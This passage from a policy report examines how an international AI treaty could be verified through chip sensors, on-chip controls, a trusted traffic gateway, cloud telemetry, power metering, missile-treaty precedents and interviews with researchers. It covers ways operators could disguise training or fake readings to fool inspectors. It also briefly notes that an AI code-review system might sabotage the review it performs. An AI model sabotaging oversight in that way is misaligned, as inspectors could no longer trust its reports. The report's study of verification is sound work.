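Results from one chip may also not hold for a data center. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than today's large models, and the operator in the test did not adapt to the detector. If every chip in the 10,000-chip hall gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 19 a minute. They could ignore isolated alarms, because a hidden run on 1,000 chips should set off hundreds of sensors at almost the same time. But a software update might change the current of thousands of chips at once and look much the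 same. Only tests on whole clusters can show how often that happens.

Sensors can also expose the company's secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can, under certain conditions, leak data from a chip, while totals for a whole facility do not. Kimpson's sensor took about 200,000 readings a second. An inspectorate that used such sensors would have to analyse the readings on site and release only the alarms.

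### Controls inside the chip

Chip makers could also build checks into the chips, which would give inspectors more exact information than outside sensors. Some of the necessary features are already common. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing lets several parties run an agreed program on data that none of them, including the machine's owner, can read. The chip then signs a record of which program it ran. The UK AI Security Institute has used this technique in a pilot with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined to run safety tests on models without exposing confidential data.

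Stricter controls could include a meter that counts a chip's operations and a licensing system that makes the chip slow down or stop unless it regularly receives a new permit. Licensing would affect even hidden chips, but whoever issued the permits could switch off a rival's data centers. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Harack and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for a treaty. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security features of its own chips and those of its competitor AMD. Harack and colleagues add that the confidential computing in Nvidia's H100 generation was not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Governments also cannot examine a finished chip thoroughly, because nobody knows how to map its tens of billions of transistors without destroying it. China therefore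 could not confirm that an American-designed chip had no hidden functions, and the United States would have the same problem with a Chinese one.

Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide would cost about $600 billion. Separate monitoring devices look cheaper and faster, and inspectors could attach some of them to existing chips.

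### A gateway neither side has to trust

The two sides may not trust each other to build the equipment that computes the fingerprints. The company may suspect that the inspectors' equipment secretly sends out trade secrets, and the inspectors may suspect that the company's equipment secretly lets data through.

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters give each side a copy of the data passing between the components. The company can calculate the fingerprints itself and compare them with the messages going to the inspectors to confirm that nothing else is leaving. The inspectors can likewise check that the company has not changed the fingerprints in transit.

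The gateway also removes ways for either side to hide messages in ordinary traffic. It sends data on a fixed schedule and overwrites parts of each message that do not affect its content, some of them with random numbers. To choose each random number, both sides first commit to secret values, then reveal and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one side is honest.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. For a site with 100,000 chips, the company would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the chips, and more efficient storage could greatly reduce that. In June 2026 the device was still a design. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits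 per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Companies already sell equipment that does parts of the job at full speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

Exact reruns are harder because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so the answers may not match exactly. If inspectors tolerate small differences, some data could be smuggled out in the answers. In one worst-case estimate, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes answers exactly repeatable would reduce this risk. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such software for a large model in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

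The gateway also monitors only what crosses the boundary, so a company could violate a limit on training by training a forbidden model inside and keeping it there. If the company used that model to answer customers, reruns with the declared model should expose the difference. If it used the model only for research inside the building, inspectors would have to rely on sensors or on taps between the chips.

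### What each design takes for granted

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Cankaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main idea | Six largely independent layers: controls in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Monitored data centers and a neutral one for checking their work | A gateway that fingerprints all traffic |
| Assumptions | A violation takes thousands of chips for months, and states try hard to hide it | Small sites matter, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules may cover secret military work | The site serves a language model, and the gateway is its only connection |
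| Cost | Up to one device per chip, so possibly millions | Major investment in monitoring equipment and the shared data center | A small team for a few months, plus storage |
| Timeline | Staff-based layers first, technical ones after more research | A few years of serious effort | A demonstration within months of starting |
| Unsolved problems | Estimating a chip's work from outside, and detecting false records | Securing the shared facility against state hackers, and building fast network equipment that both sides trust | Exact reruns, and physical control of the building |

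The layers that Baker and colleagues describe would strengthen one another, because an operator who interferes with a sensor may need help from several employees, any of whom could report it. But some layers share weaknesses. Network taps and power sensors both rely on inspectors finding every chip, and on the same trusted facility to check what the operator declares. If a government compromised that facility, several apparently separate checks could fail together.

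Harack and colleagues make the most demanding assumptions, which suits a treaty with a limit as low as the MIRI draft's. But their design cannot fully check models that use the internet while they work. These models exchange data with computers outside the monitored system, and inspectors may be unable to reconstruct everything that happened. A treaty could exempt such use, confine it to certain pods or accept weaker checks on it.

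Cankaya and colleagues solve a narrower problem, so their time and cost estimates do not cover a complete system. A treaty would also need the trusted facility, the sensors and the physical security that they leave to others.

### How soon the designs could work

Researchers disagree about how ready these designs are, partly because they are judging different equipment. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They argued that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. Koopmanschap and Barten go further, judging that inspectors, cameras, sensors and reruns are together technically sufficient for known sites. Their conclusion depends on being able to shut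 down whatever inspectors cannot verify, and they do not assess whether governments would accept this.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Coarse power monitoring is already deployable, as are programs that recognise training when the operator cooperates. The mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least mature. They include on-chip meters, which still require research, and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, these controls would come into general use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that by then chip production may no longer be concentrated in a few companies, which is what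 makes such controls practical.

Harack and colleagues sound more optimistic. They expect that governments could verify rules on data centers within a few years, though they too rate such rules as unverifiable today. Their shorter timeline depends mainly on using features that chips already have and on devices outside the chip. They think engineers might design, build and install these devices in as little as several months. Eleven months after their paper, the gateway by Cankaya and colleagues was still only a design. The estimate assumed a serious effort, which hardly anyone had funded, so this does not refute it. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main types of device, about the price of 140 H100s.

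Ansari's assessment noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms about training. Kimpson's November experiment has since provided a first, encouraging figure. This result brings sensors closer to use but does not advance the shared facility or on-chip meters.

Ansari also argues that a treaty needs equipment that is tamper-evident, as in IAEA inspections, rather than impossible to defeat. This standard is sensible if the evidence arrives in time. Finding a damaged enclosure after a month is of limited use when a forbidden run takes 12 days. AI seals would have to report remotely, or the treaty would have to make forbidden runs slower.

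Scher and Thiergart describe a way to slow training runs that needs only minor changes to existing technology. Technicians would group chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text, so a model running on the pod can still answer questions, but they cannot carry the large updates that pods exchange when they train a model together. A single pod of 128 H100s would need about 91 days to reach 10^24 FLOP at 50 percent utilisation in FP8. Inspectors visiting monthly would therefore arrive during the run, and would mainly have to check that nobody had added a faster cable. The protection would weaken as developers learned to train models over slow connections, and Scher and Thiergart count such progress among the main difficulties for any verification system.

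## Telemetry: from missile tests to cloud computing

Many of those designs still need new equipment, but cloud companies already hold much of the data that inspectors would want. A treaty could require them to hand it over. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable commitment in 1991, when they agreed to let each other read the telemetry from their missile tests.

### Missile tests that both sides could read

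During a test flight, instruments on a long-range missile measured its acceleration, its temperatures and the moment each stage separated, and a transmitter broadcast the readings. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver could record them. The START treaty, which expired in December 2009 after 15 years in force, barred the United States and Russia from encrypting or jamming these broadcasts in almost all tests. The two countries also exchanged tapes of the data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol* shows that each side had to supply the machines for playing its tapes and explain what each number in the data stream measured.

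START limited throw-weight, the total weight a country's missiles could carry towards their targets. Analysts used acceleration to help estimate throw-weight, because a given thrust accelerates a lighter missile faster. If acceleration rises by 5 percent when a missile drops an object and the thrust stays the same, the object made up about 5 percent of the mass. Analysts also counted how many times a missile released a dummy warhead or simulated a release, which showed how many warheads that type could carry.

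The telemetry did not show how many missiles a country had or how many warheads a particular missile carried. Inspectors checked those numbers on the ground. But handing over a false tape was risky, because the other side could compare it with its own recording of the broadcast. Inspectors have no independent record to compare with a cloud company's customer records unless they install their own instruments.

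### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20, a medium-range Soviet missile assembled at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The same plant kept making the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gate around the clock to count missiles, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant, and Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket motor factory in Utah.

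The inspectors weighed and measured every railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. An X-ray machine showed the length of the second stage, which was 20 centimetres longer on the SS-25 than on the banned missile. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also open a canister of their choice. If 80 canisters left in a year, these checks had a 10 percent chance of finding a single banned missile, so the inspectors relied mainly on the X-rays.

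In March 1990 Soviet officials let three railcars leave without an X-ray because the two sides disagreed over how to operate the X-ray machine, store its tapes and protect people from radiation. Experts from both governments met at the plant and agreed on procedures, and the machine was working by the end of the month. An AI treaty should settle such details before inspectors install any meters.

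Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watching the factory gate at Votkinsk gathered good evidence that no SS-20s were leaving. Inspectors later used the same method under START to count new mobile missiles and record their serial numbers, which satellites could not do. This monitoring could not detect a missile assembled at a secret plant. In a data center, the equivalents of the gate are the power supply and the outside network cables. Inspectors can meter the power and tap the cables without seeing the company's models.

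### How New START narrowed the exchange

The Americans left Votkinsk in December 2009, and New START, which took effect in 2011, did not provide for their return. It only required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before new missiles left the factory.

The new treaty also cut the exchange of telemetry to at most five launches a year. Each country chose which of its own launches to share, according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010). Russia had argued that a full exchange was unfair because it was testing new missiles while the United States was testing old ones. The United States could accept the cut because New START did not limit throw-weight. The two sides declared how many warheads each missile carried, and inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *New START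 at a Glance* explains. By then the telemetry exchange served mainly to build confidence.

New START expired in February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Both countries still have satellites, which can probably count launchers but are much less reliable for warheads (Deep Cuts, *After New START*). Their promise not to interfere with each other's satellites lapsed with the treaty (Council on Foreign Relations, *Nukes Without Limits*). Six months later there was no replacement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

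### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a job without reading the customer's data:

| Record | Why the provider has it | What it says about the work |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and owners | Contracts, fraud checks | Nothing directly |
| Payment | Billing | Nothing directly, but it may reveal who is behind the customer |
| Number and type of chips | Billing, scheduling | Whether a large training run was possible |
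| Duration | Billing | With the chip count, an upper limit on the computation |
| Network pattern | Managing capacity | Regular exchanges among many chips suggest training |
| Power and other chip readings | Cooling, finding faults | In tests, good evidence of training |

The first four records identify customers who could have trained a large model. Inspectors need the last two to judge whether those customers trained one or only ran a finished one. Training requires about three times as much computation per token as running the same model, because the chips must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Another clue is the rhythm of a large training run, which typically repeats about once a second.

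The results mentioned earlier come from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari sampled these once a second during 1,404 runs. Their program caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of other work. If it checked a chip doing other work every 30 seconds and its errors were evenly spread, it would raise about 88 false alarms a day, so a provider would investigate only persistent alarms.

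The fall to 43 percent came from a test in which the customer knew how the program worked and could run a copy of it, switching to other work whenever the copy flagged the job. The program still caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised jobs spread over several chips, and those jobs matter more for a treaty aimed at large runs. But these tests used at most eight chips at a time, far fewer than a large run needs.

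All this assumes the readings are real. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that whoever controls the machine can invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. A better program cannot solve that problem. Their sensor avoids it by clamping to the power cable, and the four disguises they tried against it slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. But such a sensor may depend on recordings of permitted work, and a small amount of training mixed into those recordings can spoil them. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to a calibration recording of about 28 minutes was enough to hide training that shared a chip with permitted work.

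### One meter for a whole site

Sensors on every chip would be expensive, but a single meter on the building's power supply may be enough to detect the rhythm of a large training run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their program follows the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a large run. The meter needs only two readings a second.

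At that rate, a site with no large training run would produce about three false alarms a day. Combining the results over a day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but the program still caught 87 percent of the disguised runs within a day. In a small test on real training, the disguise required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

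These results come from a simulation, not a real data center. One job accounted for 90 percent of the simulated computers' peak power, so the results do not show that a meter would detect a run on 1,000 chips at a site with 10,000. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm, and some permitted AI work might too.

Ansari raises the more basic problem that the distinction between training a model and running it may stop being useful. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is the model producing answers between updates to its parameters. A treaty that relied on telemetry would therefore need to define how to count jobs that combine training and running.

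### The American rule of 2024

Governments considered using cloud companies in this way well before these experiments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, proposed that providers act as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of AI rules (quoted in Rahman and Tajdari). In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

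The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021, which the revocation left in place. That order does not bind cloud companies until the department completes a rule.

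The closest American equivalent now is the export rule of November 19, 2026, which requires data centers abroad to investigate who owns their customers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers, but not the companies that rent out the chips, to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Neither law gives an international inspectorate access to cloud records.

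### What a telemetry demand must specify

If an inspectorate asked for "usage data", each company would send different records, so the treaty or its technical annex would have to settle at least the following points. The values are illustrative.

| Point | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Fields | The six kinds of record above, plus the site, the chips' serial numbers and the declared purpose |
| Threshold | Any customer that uses more than 28,000 H100-hours in 30 days, counting all its jobs and related companies |
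| Frequency | A notice before large jobs start, then daily totals |
| Retention | Five years for the records, one year for detailed chip readings |
| Authentication | Signatures from the chips where possible, and a meter that inspectors own |
| Queries | Named inspectorate staff only, with a logged reason for each search |
| False data | A treaty violation in itself, and an offence under national law, with time to correct honest mistakes |

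The threshold uses chip-hours because the provider can count them without knowing the number format or how hard the chips worked. In FP8 at 50 percent utilisation, the threshold of 28,000 H100-hours amounts to about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the MIRI draft's limit. But 39 chips running for a month would reach it, so many ordinary customers would appear in the records. A higher threshold would keep them out of the records but make it easier to divide a forbidden run among several providers. To detect that, the inspectorate would have to add up each customer's use across all providers.

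Daily reports are frequent enough for a 12-day run on 1,000 chips, but 100,000 chips could finish the same run within hours, so jobs of that size need advance notice. Storage is a minor problem. Nine four-byte readings a second from each of 100,000 chips add up to about 114 terabytes a year. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the network traffic that a company would have to keep for a site of that size under the gateway described earlier.

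Authentication would be the hardest to achieve. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements: a way of reading the chip that its owner cannot alter, signatures that prevent old data from being replayed, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Until chips can provide all three, the inspectors' own meter is the best check on the company's figures.

### A sample record

This invented record describes a job on 2,000 rented chips:

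| Field | Entry | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Example Translation Ltd, owned by Example Holdings | Company registers |
| Payer | Example Holdings | Bank records |
| Site | Data center 14, hall B | A visit, or the chips' location signals |
| Chips | 2,000 H100s, serial numbers attached | The treaty's chip register |
| Time | March 1 to 10, without interruption | Power meter |
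| Chip-hours | 480,000 | Invoice |
| Declared purpose | Answering users' questions | Rerunning a random sample |
| Most it could have computed, in FP8 at 50 percent utilisation | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Calculated from the chip-hours |
| Power | 1.4 megawatts on average, lowest at night | Power meter |
| Network | Mostly traffic with users, little between machines | Network taps |
| Training alarms | 3 percent of readings, none persistent | The inspectorate's own program |
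| Signature | Provider's key and the chips' keys | The inspectorate's list of keys |

Nothing in the record points to training. Power use follows users' daily habits, and the alarms are no more frequent than the program's normal error rate would produce. But the job was larger than the MIRI draft's limit, so it would be a sensible choice for a closer check.

The fields in the record also need different sources, because a customer could lie about the purpose but not easily about the invoice. If the provider helped with the deception, it could falsify both, and inspectors would have to rely on their meter, the chip register and the bank.

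### Asking a chip where it is

Inspectors could confirm the site without a visit if the chips reported their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers in known places send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the message was sent, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area further.

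An operator can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip appear farther from the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip signs with. Someone who extracts it can put it in another device, which then answers from the declared site while the chip works elsewhere. The method is also limited to showing where a chip is.

Chips could also report how they are used. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that chips could automatically notify inspectors of unauthorised work, though this would require new hardware and its manufacturers' cooperation.

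### A site that draws too much power

Inspectors can use power readings to check a company's reported chip count. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about one kilowatt per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10 megawatts supports roughly 10,000 H100s. If a site draws 10 megawatts and its operator reports 6,000 H100s in use, the remaining 4 megawatts could run 4,000 more chips, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

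There may be innocent reasons for the gap. Idle chips still use electricity, and cooling takes more in hot weather. The building may also contain ordinary servers, older and less efficient chips or charging batteries, or the meter may be faulty. Inspectors would ask the operator to account for the difference item by item:

| Use | Power |
|---|---|
| 6,000 chips in use | 6.0 megawatts |
| 2,000 idle chips at 250 watts each | 0.5 megawatts |
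| Ordinary servers and storage | 1.2 megawatts |
| Extra cooling on a hot day | 0.8 megawatts |
| Unexplained | 1.5 megawatts |

The remaining 1.5 megawatts could supply 1,500 H100s, enough to reach the limit in about eight days. Inspectors could check the hourly readings first. If the gap shrinks on cool nights, cooling is a likely cause. If it stays constant, they have reason to visit and count the chips.

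A matching total would be much weaker evidence. Wasil and colleagues suggested in 2024 that inspectors convert a site's energy use into an approximate FLOP count, though they expected this to reveal only large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham have since measured how approximate that conversion is in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The energy a chip needs per operation depends on the number format, the data, the voltage and other things the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for something else.

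On Nvidia A100s, they calculated that a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. In the best case, where inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent. If that share held for 10,000 H100s over 30 days, 3 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work could still go undetected, three times the MIRI draft's limit.

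Inspectors also have to meter every supply line, because an operator with its own generator could power part of the building without the grid meter recording it.

### Privacy, secrets and companies that own their chips

Customers may object to an inspectorate knowing what they rent, but the basic records do not contain their data, and the nine chip readings do not reveal a model's parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed a model's structure from more detailed physical signals, but the site meter's two readings a second should reveal far less.

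Trade secrets are harder to protect, because even a chip count can reveal a company's plans. If a developer suddenly rents 50,000 chips for two months, a competitor can guess that it is training a new model. The developers doing the most new work would reveal the most, as with Russia's missile tests. START barred each side from publishing the other's telemetry, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Telemetry Protocol*. A similar ban for AI would keep the data from the public but not from a rival government that received it legally.

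Foreign surveillance is the strongest objection to sharing all records with every treaty member. American companies run much of the world's cloud computing, so their records would show what businesses and ministries in many other countries rent. Under the MIRI draft, both the US and Chinese governments would receive this information. An inspectorate that kept the records and told governments only about unexplained cases would be easier to accept. Governments would have to trust its staff and computer security, since the records would be a target for every major intelligence service.

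Telemetry is least reliable for the developers a treaty would most need to monitor, because some of the largest own their data centers. No separate provider bills them or can contradict their account. They also control the machines, the logs and the maintenance staff, whereas a customer who rents chips controls only its own software. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of 20 ways to oversee models in use, found that commercial platforms already offer many useful signals, but that these cover capable, uncooperative operators and local use much less well.

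The treaty could require such owners to keep the same records as cloud companies, but inspectors would need more independent evidence before trusting those records. The monitoring network that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would have the same problem, because falsified logs would not trigger an inspection unless a meter reading, a chip register or an employee contradicted them.

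## Restricting AI research: interviews, auditors and whistleblowers

Meters and chip records can help reveal a large training run, but much of the research that makes training more efficient needs very little equipment. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 improvements to training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, tested it on a single machine with eight older chips, using about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered could do that much computation in 42 minutes.

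Barnett counted only published experiments, so the figures leave out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. The computation used to develop each improvement has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a typical improvement would take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. But researchers working in secret could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to confirm the result.

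Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. Inspectors enforcing limits on research would therefore depend heavily on the people who do that research or know about it.

### How many people matter

The MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research states must ban and which they may allow under monitoring. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, stays unrestricted unless it advances general abilities. Honest mistakes are likely, because an engineer who speeds up a medical model's training may have found a method that works for every model.

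Scher and colleagues estimated how many people work at the leading AI companies by adding up the contributors listed for six models. The total was 2,708, which they raised to 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such lists. The last column of the table assumes that two inspectors spend a day on each interview, including preparation, and work 200 days a year.

| Group | Estimated size | Inspectors needed to interview everyone once a year |
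|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds | Fewer than 10 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 50 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | 1 million | 10,000 |

Covering the technical staff alone would take half as many inspectors as the OPCW employs. Scher now considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the relevant population, and covering that many people would take hundreds of inspectors.

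Scher also guesses that a ban with serious penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. For a field of 5,000 researchers, that leaves the equivalent of 50 to 500 people. The paper that introduced DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors, so even a widely obeyed ban could leave enough people for a serious secret project.

### Checks inside a declared company

Scher lists 28 measures, five of which would help prevent violations but not detect them. Companies with the relevant expertise, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would declare themselves to the inspectorate and accept several kinds of checks.

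The cheapest check is a signed statement in which five or more employees from different divisions regularly confirm that no forbidden research is under way or planned. American law already requires chief executives to certify their company's accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. A secret team can defeat this check by hiding its work from the signatories. The check could still be useful, because inspectors would know to interview any employee who refuses to sign.

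The company could also keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of its computing jobs, and hand over whichever inspectors request. Inspectors would compare these records with the products the company releases. If the company signs each version of its code cryptographically, it cannot secretly rewrite the code's history, but it can still leave a project out of the records from the start.

Resident auditors have a better chance of noticing such an omission, because they would see which teams receive chips and who is missing from their normal work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI research would be harder to monitor on site than a reactor, however, because a researcher can test an idea at home on rented chips. Under the MIRI draft, the auditors would come from the United States and China, so OpenAI would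 have Chinese auditors in its offices and DeepSeek would have American ones. Each government would suspect the other's auditors of spying.

AI-assisted code review would reveal less to inspectors, because an AI system would screen the company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. Companies already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, and engineers could adapt some of these. Proving that the company submits everything is harder. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody can trick the reviewing system and that the system does not sabotage the review.

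Code review at large sites could expose research done elsewhere. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a hidden team with a few dozen chips would want to try its methods on a big cluster. If inspectors there find an unfamiliar training method, they can ask where it came from. A government with a large hidden cluster could avoid this risk by testing its methods on that cluster instead.

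Scher suggests international warrants to search buildings, files and computers outside declared companies. These searches would have to be unannounced. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search may turn up written evidence. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would approve each warrant, which would make it harder for a government to be lenient with its own researchers or for foreign investigators to overreach.

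The ranks in the next table come from Scher's informal weighing of costs and benefits, which does not include prices.

| Method | Scher's rank | Readiness | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 4th of 8 for hidden projects | Straightforward | Possible misconduct by the interviewers |
| International search warrants | 5th of 8 for hidden projects | A standard police method, but without an international court to approve it | Tip-offs and foreign overreach |
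| AI-assisted code review | 1st of 12 for declared organisations | Tools exist but need adapting | Proof that the review is complete and reliable |
| Resident auditors | 2nd of 12 | Long established in nuclear power | Harder for companies to accept than handing over records |
| Signed statements | 6th of 12 | Straightforward and cheap | Ineffective against a highly competent violator |
| Records on request | 10th of 12 | Easier than placing auditors | Weaker evidence than auditors can provide |

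### Rules for a protected interview

Interviews need no new technology, but the MIRI draft leaves most of the procedure open. Its Article IX, on checking research limits, does not mention lawyers, recordings or self-incrimination. A treaty annex could settle the main points like this:

| Point | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Choice of person | Inspectors choose from staff lists and other records, mostly at random, and the employer cannot send a substitute |
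| People present | Two inspectors of different nationalities, the inspectorate's interpreter and the interviewee's lawyer |
| Recording | One encrypted copy, which only a neutral judge can open, after a complaint of misconduct |
| Lawyer | The interviewee chooses from an independent list and the inspectorate pays |
| Self-incrimination | Prosecutors may not use the answers against the interviewee, except to punish deliberate lies |
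| Trade secrets | Questions cover only possible violations, and inspectors may not join an AI company for two years after leaving |
| Reprisal | For two years, an employer that dismisses or demotes an interviewee must prove an unrelated reason |
| Family | The inspectorate offers to move close relatives, including parents and siblings, before the interview |

Selecting interviewees at random protects people who have something to report, because an invitation does not suggest that they asked to be interviewed. All interviews should also last about the same length of time, because the employer will notice if most people leave after an hour and one stays all afternoon.

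The recording would guard against misconduct by inspectors. But interviewees could not safely use it to show a suspicious government that they had kept quiet, because anyone who refused to release their own recording would then seem to have talked.

The rule on self-incrimination is necessary because the treaty would make the research itself a crime. Without it, someone who took part in a secret project could go to prison for describing it. Prosecutors should still be able to use evidence they find independently, or the project's leaders could escape punishment by confessing first.

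Moving an interviewee's family abroad is the hardest promise to keep. If the family leaves shortly before the interview, the government has reason to think the interviewee will reveal something. The inspectorate could lower this risk by offering ordinary travel, such as a long stay abroad, to many families at once, but that would be expensive and the government could refuse exit permits.

### Officials from the home state

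Under Article IX, the United States and China conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state may oversee them "to ensure no misconduct". The concern is reasonable, because an interviewer from a rival government could try to recruit the researcher as a spy or ask about trade secrets.

Whether oversight stops interviewees from speaking candidly depends on who is breaking the rules. If a company or a rogue academic is hiding research from its own government, that government also wants the truth, so having an official in the room may do little harm. If the government itself runs the secret project, the official represents the suspect. Scher's 2026 paper keeps the option of oversight and cites the chemical treaty as a precedent for interviews, but that treaty has the same defect.

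A simple calculation shows how much candour matters. Suppose 20 of the 5,000 researchers know about a secret project, and each has a 10 percent chance of revealing it in an interview. If inspectors interview all 5,000,

chance that at least one reveals it = 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent.

If an official's presence cuts each person's chance to 1 percent, the result falls to 18 percent. These probabilities are invented. The real result could be worse, because colleagues under the same orders may all stay silent. A government could also keep its project's staff off every list inspectors choose from.

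Excluding the official would help, though in Iraq most of the people UNMOVIC invited to private interviews refused. The draft also requires everything to be shared with both governments, so a Chinese engineer's account of a secret Chinese project would go to Beijing. Another clause protects informants' identities, but when only 20 people know a fact, revealing it may identify the source. The treaty could let the technical body withhold testimony from the accused state until inspectors have reached the site and the witness is safe.

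Article IX is also too narrow because it provides for interviews only with researchers. An electrician or a purchasing clerk may know more about a hidden cluster than the scientists who use it. Scher would have inspectors interview officials too. Inspectors should be able to question anyone who could help them compare accounts.

### Polygraphs

Inspectors would often have to judge whether someone is lying. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests. But Scher, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, says scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher suggests more research and argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

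Polygraph screening works badly when few people are lying. Suppose a test caught 80 percent of liars and wrongly flagged 16 percent of honest people. Among 5,000 researchers with 20 liars, it would flag 16 liars and 797 honest people, and miss four liars. Only 2 percent of those flagged would be lying. Inspectors would have to investigate all 813, and a hostile government could use the results to punish innocent researchers. A treaty should not treat a polygraph result as evidence of a violation.

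### When staff come forward

Inspectors can interview only people they know about, but a whistleblower can report a project that inspectors have never heard of. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways of finding hidden projects. Random interviews would also help, since someone who wants to talk could do so without first contacting the inspectorate.

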